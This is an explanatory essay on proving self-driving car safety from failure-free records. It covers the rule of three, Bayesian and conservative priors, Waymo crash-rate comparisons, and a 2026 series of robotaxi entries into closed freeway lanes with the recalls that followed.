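Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series included a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

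Driving is continuous rather than a series of separate trials, so a rate per mile is a more natural starting point. If violations occur independently at an average of λ per mile, the number in m miles follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of none is e^(−λm). Setting this to 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/m, which is the rule of three with miles in place of trials. For 99% confidence, 2.996 becomes −ln 0.01 = 4.605.

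| Trials without a violation | Upper bound, 95% confidence | Upper bound, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30% (1 in 334) | 0.46% (1 in 218) |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% (1 in 33,400) | 0.0046% (1 in 21,700) |
| 10 million | 0.000030% (1 in 3.3 million) | 0.000046% (1 in 2.2 million) |

The example requirement in an earlier section was no more than one unjustified departure from the drivable area per 100,000 hours, with 95% confidence. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 300,000 hours without such a departure, or 9 million miles at 30 miles per hour. One car driving 10 hours a day would need 82 years, but a fleet of 1,000 would need a month. The calculation assumes that the miles are independent and that the software stays the same. A later section shows what happens when these assumptions fail.

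Published bounds for the same clean record can differ by almost a quarter, because many statistical programs calculate a two-sided interval. These programs allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so they solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025 and get about 3.7/n. Bland's *Detecting a single event* gives a limit of 0.37% for 1,000 clean cases, where the table above has 0.30%. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that this "95%" interval really gives 97.5% confidence, because a rate can't be below zero and all the possible error is at the top. The difference is trivial for most purposes, but the result of one Waymo comparison below depends on it.

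### Neither a probability of safety nor an estimate

The 95% means that the method gives a bound that is too low in at most 5% of tests. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the bound calculated from a particular test. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, explains in a footnote that once the data are in, the true rate either lies below the calculated bound or doesn't.

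The difference can be large. Suppose a company tests 100 planners on 1,000 scenes each. Ten of them never fail, and the other 90 fail in 0.3% of scenes. All ten good planners will have clean records, and so will four or five of the others. About 30% of the planners with clean records will therefore have a failure rate of 0.3%, although each passed a test at 95% confidence. With a different mix of planners the share would be different, and a clean record gives no information about the mix. (The next section covers Bayesian methods, which add such information.)

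The bound is also a poor estimate of the rate. Hanley and Lippman-Hand used the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make tissue show up on a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one had caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate, but 167 patients without a reaction don't show that the new agent is twelve times as dangerous. The observed frequency of zero isn't a credible estimate either. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that a doctor choosing between the agents should use neither number.

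For people who need a single figure, Quigley, Revie and Dawson suggest 2/(5n) in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, because it keeps the largest expected error small. For 167 patients this is 0.24%. The bound is 7.5 times as high, which shows how far a "worst case" can be from a reasonable guess.

Using the upper bound in place of an estimate isn't always cautious. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn, the daughter of one of them, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Her chance of having the disorder is about 2% if the test's false-positive rate is set to the upper bound, 3 in 13,000, and 100% if it is set to zero, so the "pessimistic" rate makes the alarm easier to dismiss. Similarly, if a runtime guard had never raised a false alarm, an engineer who assumed the highest plausible false-alarm rate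 would be too quick to ignore its first warning.

### Whose rate the bound applies to

A driving record with no violations puts an upper bound on the violation rate of whoever was driving. If the drivers were human, that bound doesn't apply to a planner trained on their recordings.

The rule of three applies only if violations could have appeared in the count. In NAVSIM, for example, the human drivers have no drivable-area failures in about 12,000 test scenes, because the benchmark's developers removed the scenes in which they failed. The rule would put the drivers' failure rate below 1 in 4,000, but that bound doesn't hold even for them. The best planner fails in about 1 in 110 of the same scenes, 36 times the supposed limit.

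Without such a filter, the bound for the drivers is sound but often weak. If nobody left the drivable area in 3,600 miles of recordings, the size of the dataset behind NAVSIM, the drivers' rate is at most about one departure in 1,200 miles. A hundred times as much driving without a departure would lower that to one in 120,000 miles, but it still wouldn't bound the planner's rate. For example, it couldn't have distinguished planners A and B in the previous section, which both matched the recordings exactly.

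A low crash rate for human drivers is little evidence that a program will have a low rate in similar traffic. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that imitates ordinary traffic, in which researchers ran Autoware's planner about 6,000 times. The planner had perfect information about surrounding objects and traffic lights, but it crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, more than 2,000 times the average human rate of 1.86 per million miles. Simulated traffic may be harder or easier than real traffic, and because Autoware's planner is mostly hand-written, the result doesn't measure what imitation learning loses.

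The planner's exposure starts to accumulate only when its own actions decide where the car goes. Even then, Kalra and Paddock note, developers almost always tested their cars with trained operators ready to take over. If an operator grabs the wheel just before the car mounts the kerb, no violation is recorded, but that result is partly due to the operator. Developers then have to work out what the car would have done alone, and count the incident if it would have left the road.

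### Fatal crashes and 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock asked how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With zero deaths in the test, the distance is

n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the required distance. At 99% confidence the distance rises to about 420 million miles, and at 50%, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, it falls to 64 million. More frequent events require far less driving. Reported injuries occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one are enough.

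Stricter targets also require more driving without a death. Showing that a system meets the American death rate for the first half of 2026, 1.02 per 100 million miles, would take 294 million miles without a death. For the European Union's example of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, it would take 30 million hours, or 900 million miles at 30 miles per hour.

These distances assume that nobody dies. With one death, the bound comes from the probability of zero or one death. If x is the expected number of deaths during the test, the equation becomes e^(−x)(1 + x) = 0.05, and x rises from 3.00 to 4.74. Each further death adds about 1.5 to x.

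| Deaths during the test | Upper bound on the expected number | Miles needed to show 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

The developer has to choose a row before the test begins. Suppose it plans for 275 million miles, has one death, and extends the test to 435 million. A fleet with exactly the human death rate could then pass either by having no deaths in the first 275 million miles (a 5% probability) or by having one death there and none in the next 160 million (2.6%). The chance of wrongly passing is therefore 7.6%, and it rises further if the developer would also extend the test after a second death.

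A zero-death test also fails many fleets that are safer than human drivers. A fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Even a fleet with a tenth of the human rate would fail about a quarter of the time. So a developer with a good car still needs to plan for some deaths and for the longer test distances they would require.

Showing that a car is modestly safer than human drivers is much harder. A fleet whose true death rate is 20% below the human one, or 0.872 per 100 million miles, would have about 43 deaths on average in 5 billion miles, compared with 54 for human drivers. The count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √43, or 6.6, and 95% confidence requires a gap of 1.645 standard deviations, or 11 deaths. The expected gap becomes that large at roughly 5 billion miles. But the fleet's count will be above its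 own average about half the time, and then the test fails. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet must drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of passing, which would take the hundred cars about 500 years. For an improvement of 5%, the distance is 215 billion miles.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objects that these calculations use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. Young used exact Poisson limits for zero to ten fatal crashes and concluded that demonstrating safety typically takes only millions of miles. The objection barely changes the 20% case, because the normal approximation is within a few percent at 43 deaths, but it matters for large improvements. For a fleet that halves the death rate, Kalra and Paddock's simpler formula gives about 500 million miles. Fewer than three deaths would be expected over that distance, so the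 exact table above should replace the formula. Most of the difference between "billions" and "millions" comes from how much safer than human drivers the cars are assumed to be.

### Zero serious injuries in three cities

Waymo reports that its robotaxis drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the RAND example. It doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it considers even this mileage too small for one. Its most severe category is crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody, and the count is zero in three of its five cities.

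The table compares each zero with Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, which comes from police reports and is adjusted for where in the city Waymo's cars drive. Rates are per million miles.

| City | Miles (millions) | Human benchmark | Crashes expected at that rate | One-sided 95% bound | Two-sided 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 10.1 | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 3.6 | 0.142 | 0.175 |
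| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 1.9 | 0.347 | 0.428 |

Both bounds for Los Angeles are far below the benchmark, and a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would have had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of recording no crashes.

In Austin, the one-sided bound is below the benchmark and the two-sided bound is just above it. The bounds disagree because a fleet with the human rate would have had a 2.8% chance of no such crashes, which is below the one-sided cutoff of 5% but above the two-sided cutoff of 2.5%. The one-sided bound suits a requirement of the form "no more than X", while the two-sided interval suits a question about whether the rates differ in either direction. Either choice is defensible if the analyst makes it before seeing the data. Waymo says it uses exact Poisson intervals at the 95% level, which are two-sided by convention. Another 600,000 miles without a serious injury would have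 put both bounds below the benchmark, so the difference is too small to treat one result as proof of safety and the other as a failure.

Waymo's record of zero violations in Atlanta is too little evidence to tell whether its rate there is below the human benchmark. A fleet with the human rate would have had a 15% chance of the same record, and even the one-sided upper bound on Waymo's rate is more than 50% above the benchmark. To bring the bound below the benchmark, Waymo would need about 13.6 million miles there without a violation, 5 million more than it had. Its record in other cities makes a low rate in Atlanta likely.

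It's better to combine all five cities than only the three with no serious-injury crashes, because choosing cities by their results would bias the bound. Those three alone would give a bound of 0.031 per million miles. Waymo's percentages imply about three serious-injury crashes across all five cities, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, where the benchmark predicts 58. Three events correspond to an upper bound of 7.75 in the table for the RAND example, so the overall rate is at most 0.029 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for the benchmark. This is strong evidence that Waymo's rate is below the benchmark, and it doesn't depend on any city having had zero crashes.

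A count of zero is also sensitive to missing records. Waymo classifies injuries from police reports, and if it can't get a report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown". Counting one such case in Austin would raise the one-sided bound from 0.142 to 0.225, well above the benchmark. Empty cars also affect the comparison because they have no occupants to injure, which is a real benefit but not a result of better driving. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found nobody aboard in 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that they judged serious enough to report to the police.

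Teoh and colleagues also give an example of a zero that proves little. Waymo had no fatal crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet with that rate would average only about one fatal crash over Waymo's mileage, and would have none about a third of the time. The upper bound on Waymo's rate is 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

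They add that a lower crash rate than people's does not make a deployment "safe", since the human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Showing that a car matches the competent and careful driver in the new UN rules would require a longer clean record than showing that it crashes less often than people do.

### Single-vehicle crashes as a stand-in

None of these figures counts departures from the drivable area. The closest is probably the number of single-vehicle crashes, many of which happen when a car runs off the road. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) developed the eleven crash types that Waymo uses. Over the distance Waymo drove through June 2026, human drivers would have had 54 single-vehicle crashes that set off an airbag, while Waymo had none. The one-sided bound is 3/54, so Waymo's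 rate is at most about 6% of the human rate, or one crash per 91 million miles. Waymo also had far fewer single-vehicle crashes with any injury than expected, 2 rather than 72.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined the mix of crash types in federal reports from all the companies that filed them, which requires no mileage figures. Depending on the definitions, the share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The lower rate of single-vehicle crashes among driverless cars therefore isn't just a side effect of having fewer crashes overall.

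But the category depends on what the car hit. Jang checked the classification against a field that records whether the car hit a fixed object, such as a pole or a tree. A car can hit a fixed object without leaving the road, and it can leave the road without a single-vehicle crash by rolling over a low kerb, driving along a verge or entering a closed lane. If it mounts the pavement and hits someone, that counts as a pedestrian crash. Counting only crashes in which an airbag deployed excludes most of the remaining minor departures.

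Converting the bound on these crashes into a bound on departures requires knowing what share of departures end in such a crash. If the share is 1 in 10, the bound of one crash per 91 million miles becomes one departure per 9 million miles, or 300,000 hours at 30 miles per hour, which easily satisfies the example requirement of one per 100,000 hours. If the share is 1 in 100, the bound is one departure per 30,000 hours, which falls well short. The share must be at least about 1 in 30 for the bound to meet the requirement. Waymo's published data don't give the share, and the only reliable way to find it is to count the departures themselves, which would make the proxy unnecessary.

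### A hundred rules with no violations

A planner has to obey many rules, and a clean record usually covers all of them at once. Suppose a planner with 100 rules drives a million miles without breaking any. The rule of three bounds each rule at 3 violations per million miles. Adding these bounds suggests that the planner could commit 300 violations per million miles, or one every 3,300 miles.

Adding the upper limits for all 100 kinds of violation gives 300 per million miles, which is a hundred times too high. The planner had no violations of any kind in a million miles, so the rule of three applies directly to the total rate, which is at most 3 per million. The sum would be right only if all 100 rates were at their limits together, and then a clean record would be practically impossible. Quigley and colleagues warn about this effect in medicine, where combining several upper bounds makes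 the result more pessimistic than the stated 5%.

The bound on the total also applies to each rule separately, because no single rate can exceed the total. But this works only if all 100 rules have zero violations. If some rules have violations and the developer reports the rest as passed, the chance that at least one rule passed by luck grows with the number of rules. For example, if 20 of the 100 rules have true rates of exactly 3 per million miles, each has a 5% chance of showing no violations. On average one of the 20 will pass, and the probability that at least one passes is 64% if the rules fail independently. The developer can correct for this by dividing the 5% by 100 and requiring 99.95% confidence for each rule, which raises the bound for a rule with no violations from 3 to 7.6 per million miles.

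Rules also differ in how often they apply. If the car met only 200 level crossings in its million miles and broke the rule at none of them, the upper bound on its failure probability is 1.5% per crossing. On the roads it drove, that equals at most 3 violations per million miles, the same bound as for any other rule. On a rural route with a crossing every 10 miles, it equals at most 1,500 per million miles. For rules like this, the developer should count crossings instead of miles.

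How a developer divides its tolerated rate of violations among rules greatly affects how much testing it needs. If it splits one violation per 100,000 hours equally among 100 rules, each rule is allowed one per 10 million hours, and demonstrating the rate for each rule takes 30 million hours without a violation. Demonstrating only the total rate takes 300,000. That is enough if the violations are about equally serious, but otherwise the test must be long enough to demonstrate the rate for the strictest rule. In the earlier table of hazards, the tolerated rate of collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist was one per 1.25 million hours. Demonstrating that rate takes 3.75 million hours without such a collision, which is slightly more than a year for a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day.

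## Adding evidence from before the test

The rule of three uses only the test record, but developers usually have other evidence before the first test mile, from checking the car's guard, running simulations and building earlier versions. Bayesian statistics combines this evidence with the record. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what an assessor believed about the violation rate before the test. The assessor multiplies the prior probability of each possible rate by the chance that a car with that rate would have produced the record, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives the posterior, the updated distribution.

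In the previous section's mix of 100 planners, the prior probability that a planner is good is 0.10, and the prior probability that it is bad is 0.90. A good planner has a clean record with probability 1, and a bad planner has one with probability 0.05. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.10 and 0.045, so a planner with a clean record is good with probability 0.10/(0.10 + 0.045), or about 69%.

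### Priors meant to be neutral

Assessors who don't know the mix often choose a prior that is supposed to favour no particular answer. A uniform prior makes every violation probability p between 0 and 1 equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, which some regulatory guidance suggests, is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), so it gives more weight to very small probabilities than the uniform prior does. After n clean trials, the 95% upper limit is about 3.0/n with the uniform prior, which matches the rule of three, and about 1.92/n with the Jeffreys prior.

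*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) compares the two priors for fatal crashes. The table gives the miles needed to reach a 95% posterior probability that the death rate is below a claimed limit. The Jeffreys figure for zero deaths follows from the 1.92/n above.

| Deaths in the test | Claimed limit per 100 million miles | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Extra miles with uniform prior |
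|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.09 | 275 million | 176 million | 56% |
| 1 | 0.412 | 1.15 billion | 0.95 billion | 21% |
| 43 | 0.872 | 6.40 billion | 6.33 billion | 1% |

With 43 deaths, the data rule out all but a narrow range of rates, and both priors are nearly flat across it. When there are no deaths, the lowest rates fit the data best, and the priors differ most there. A third candidate, proportional to 1/λ for a rate λ, doesn't produce a valid probability distribution after a test with no deaths, because it puts infinite weight near zero (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

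The uniform prior isn't neutral either. It gives a 99.99% probability that the system's failure rate is above 1 in 10,000 trials, which nobody preparing to put a car on the road would believe.

### The least favourable prior

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only beliefs they can defend instead of choosing a complete prior. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the method uses the one that supports the claim least.

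Zhao and colleagues applied this to road vehicles. Their assessor has a prior confidence θ that the car meets an engineering goal, a rate of at most ε. The assessor wants to claim that the rate is at most p, which is less strict than the goal. After n clean miles, the least favourable prior has just two points:

- It puts all of θ at the rate ε. Of all the rates that meet the goal, this one makes a clean record least likely, so the record adds as little as possible to the assessor's confidence.
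- It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p. Of all the rates that break the claim, this one is the most compatible with a clean record.

It leaves nothing between ε and p, because any probability there would support the claim. The posterior confidence in the claim is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Setting this equal to a required confidence c and solving for n gives, for small rates,

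n ≈ ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − ε).

In the published example, the claim is that the car is no deadlier than human drivers (p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile), and the goal is a hundred times stricter (ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰). With 90% prior confidence and 95% required confidence, the logarithm is ln(19/9) = 0.747, so n is 69 million miles. The classical calculation in the previous section gave 275 million.

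| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the others follow from the formula. An assessor who is undecided about whether the goal is met needs almost exactly the classical distance, and one who starts out 95% confident that it is met needs no test.

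The saving comes almost entirely from the prior. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so that record is weak evidence by itself and only raises the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%. If the earlier evidence justified a prior confidence of only 50%, the same miles would raise it to 68%, and if it justified only 10%, to 19%. The formula makes conservative assumptions about everything the assessor didn't state, but it uses the stated prior confidence, θ, without checking whether the evidence justifies it.

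The drivable-area requirement allows one unjustified departure per 100,000 hours. If the developer were already 90% confident that the true rate was ten times lower, the same method would shorten the test from 300,000 clean hours to 83,000.

### Claims stricter than the goal

No amount of fatality-free driving supports a claim stricter than the engineering goal. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the rate is at most one death per 9 billion miles and wants to claim that it is at most one per 20 billion. A car with a rate of one per 10 billion would meet the goal but not the stricter claim. The assessor's stated belief is consistent with a prior that puts 90% probability on that rate and 10% on worse ones. This prior gives the stricter claim a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. The assessor would need a separate reason to believe the stricter figure before the test.

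A claim only slightly weaker than the goal is possible but requires a lot of testing, because n is inversely proportional to p − ε. In the published example, a claim of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ would take about 68 billion clean miles, while the classical method would take 25 billion.

The method is also very sensitive to a single death. After one death, the least favourable prior moves the 90% from ε to the lowest rate that the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues set this at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since tyres and engines can always fail. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence against the whole 90%. By their formula, the distance needed to match human drivers rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with a rise from 275 million to 435 million under the classical method. With a lowest possible rate of 10⁻¹², the distance would be about 920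 million miles, so the result depends heavily on a number that hardly anyone could estimate.

### Where prior confidence can come from

Zhao and colleagues suggest getting prior confidence from a safety subsystem simple enough to verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a stop. They would start from the share of similar systems, verified in the same way, that proved free of safety faults in long use. However, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, warn that an assessor can't estimate the subsystem's effectiveness separately from the car it protects, since the car determines which dangerous situations reach the subsystem. The subsystem's record also needs to separate missed dangers from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical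 Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that a log that counts both together can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

A mathematical proof can support a guard, but Littlewood and Strigini note that proofs can contain errors and apply only to a description of the product and its surroundings. For example, a proof that a guard never approves a path outside the stored drivable area would not cover the case where the stored map is out of date. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. An assessor would need that figure to turn a proof into a probability.

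A developer's earlier products are another source of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that the next product will meet the goal as (n + 1)/(n + 2), if all n earlier products met it and the assessor has no other information. Reaching 90% takes eight earlier products that all met the goal. For the goal in the published example, confirming even one of those successes at 95% confidence takes about 27 billion miles without a death, by the rule of three. So a track record alone can't supply the 90% in that example, although it could for a goal that fleets can check in a few million miles.

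The earlier product may also be the previous version of the same car, or the same car in another city. Zhao and colleagues considered a version that had driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the claim. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no miles of its own. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. Driving the old version further eventually increases the miles the new one needs. A very long clean record suggests that the old version is almost perfect, so the assessor's remaining doubt is about whether the new one is worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which the benefit of old evidence levels off. After 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, adding up to 1,000 clean scenarios from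 the old conditions raised confidence only from 84.4% to 89.9%.

Simulation can provide far more driving than road testing, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that once the number of tests is no longer the limit, the main doubt is whether the test equipment and the pass-or-fail check are correct. A falling rate of takeovers by safety operators is even weaker evidence. Zhao and colleagues note that operators may intervene less because they trust the car more, and that the latest update can increase the rate of serious failures even if earlier updates reduced it.

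*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, called finding sufficiently strong prior beliefs "an unsolved problem". That still seems right for fatal crashes. For requirements thousands of times less strict, 90% confidence is much easier to justify, but ordinary testing is also feasible.

### The 1993 argument about very low rates

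The same problem arose before driverless cars, when regulators wanted critical systems in airliners to fail catastrophically less than once per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini asked whether anyone could show that software met this standard. They first assumed an observer with no useful prior knowledge, represented by a uniform prior on the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is then t₀/(t₀ + t), so the system has an even chance of lasting another t₀ hours. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion hours, the observer would need to see it run for a billion hours, or 114,000 years, without failing.

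Prior knowledge helps only if it nearly establishes the conclusion by itself. Suppose an observer sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. Under one of the priors that Littlewood and Strigini worked out, the observer had to start with a probability of 45.8%, so the test added about four percentage points.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid this problem. In data from one control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

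Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Both papers concern what people can demonstrate before a system enters service, and a system may well be that reliable even if no one can show it.

Industries have responded differently. Western aviation regulators accept evidence of good engineering practice and don't ask for a failure probability for software. British nuclear guidance assumed that safety software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands and relied on separate protection systems to reduce the risk further. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini rejected the common reading that they had set a universal limit of this kind. They wrote that what can be shown depends on the system and the available evidence.

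### Staged deployment

Staged deployment removes the need to show in advance that a system will be safe for its whole lifetime. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this for aircraft. A new type may have made 1,000 test flights, while the whole fleet may make hundreds of millions of flights over its lifetime. But the regulator initially needs confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet. If those months pass safely, the longer record supports the next six months of a larger fleet.

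Bishop and colleagues turned this into a method for deciding how fast a fleet may grow. They calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation over which the chance of an accident stays below an accepted limit, and each safe period extends this horizon.

A simple version starts from a probability q that the car will never commit the violation and assumes nothing about its rate otherwise. After k clean miles, the chance that the next m miles are also clean is at least the smallest value, over all rates x, of

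[q + (1 − q)(1 − x)ᵏ⁺ᵐ] / [q + (1 − q)(1 − x)ᵏ].

A car with a high rate would probably have failed already, and one with a very low rate probably won't fail soon, so the worst case lies in between. For long records, the result depends only on q and the ratio of m to k. With q = 90%:

| Length of the next stage | Chance that it is clean |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the record so far | At least 99.6% |
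| The same as the record so far | At least 97.4% |
| Ten times the record so far | At least 92.7% |
| Unlimited | At least 90% |

Suppose 100 cars each drive 10 hours a day for a year without a violation, or 365,000 hours in total. The 97.4% then applies to the next 365,000 hours. A fleet of 100 cars would take another year to drive those hours, but a fleet of 1,000 would take five weeks. A developer who wants to keep the risk per stage constant therefore has to stop and reassess more often as the fleet grows.

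This calculation needs a different least favourable prior from the one for the death rate. Zhao and colleagues show that reusing the least favourable prior from one question for another can give an answer that is too optimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for the chance of future operation without failure. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into any number of ranges and states a probability for each. The method then finds the lowest chance of failure-free operation under any prior that fits those probabilities.

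Their results show how much the shape of a prior can matter. They asked how many demands (occasions when the software has to act) the software must handle without failure to show a 99% chance of handling the next 46. With a uniform prior, it must handle 4,602. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: up to one in a million, from there to one in 10,000, and above that. With the worst prior that fits those three probabilities, it must handle 46,861. So about nine tenths of the testing in the conservative method is needed because it drops assumptions that the uniform prior makes without evidence.

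The ranges matter even more after a failure. With only two ranges, the worst case puts the better range at a failure rate of exactly zero, which the failure rules out, and the other at a failure rate close to 1. The guaranteed chance of future success is then zero, however many successes follow. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence from before the test that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

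Staged deployment also has critics. *SCSC Talk* (2022), the summary of a seminar talk on testing safety-critical systems, argues that relying on accident-free test exposure puts other road users at undue risk, and that adding a belief that the system is "probably perfect" doesn't solve this. In the example above, there is up to a 10% chance that the car will eventually commit the violation, and the public would be exposed to that risk. The talk proposes basing each expansion on the strength of the safety case instead. That seems a good condition for the first stage, when there is no record and the safety claim rests on the prior alone. Later stages can use both, since a good safety case raises q and a clean record extends the horizon.

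The record must also come from the same version of the car that will drive in the next stage. Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that changing a line of code or a single parameter in a neural network invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours. Zhao and colleagues are less strict and give an old record some weight if there is good reason to think the new version is no worse. But a developer that updates its software every few weeks would need such a reason for each update.

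## Dependent failures and changing software: robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

The bounds in the last two sections assume that violations occur independently, that the software stays the same and that somebody records every violation. These assumptions can fail, as a case from 2026 shows. Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly entered lanes that road crews had closed on American freeways. Each entry was a violation, even though nobody was hurt, because it took a car outside the drivable area.

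### The entries and the recalls

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The service eventually covered the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

The best record of the table's first entries is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo had to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo owns all the recalled cars, so no customer has to bring one in for repair. The company declares a defect, then changes the software or limits where the cars may go. For the autumn entries, the table relies on two articles that draw on a second filing: *Waymo Is Having Difficulty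 Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One entry in Phoenix, past ramp closure signs into a planned work zone |
| 19 April | Five more entries of the same kind in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving, as it had for a time after the April entries |
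| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 cars |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software, and finishes by 29 June |
| 25 June | Freeway service begins to resume |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones marked as closed |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
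| 19 November | Waymo files a second closed-lane recall, covering 4,488 cars |

That makes 24 known entries. The total is probably higher, because the first filing says Waymo considered "these and other events" and doesn't count the others. None of the 13 spring entries led to a collision or injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries either, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

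California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, based its ban on two incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). These cars are presumably among the eight in the table, but they are not the three of 9 November. On 6 November, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, until an officer swerved in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The car also briefly drove onto the shoulder, according to Rivers. The ban applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo then stopped its freeway service in the other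 states too.

### Failing to see the closure and ranking it too low

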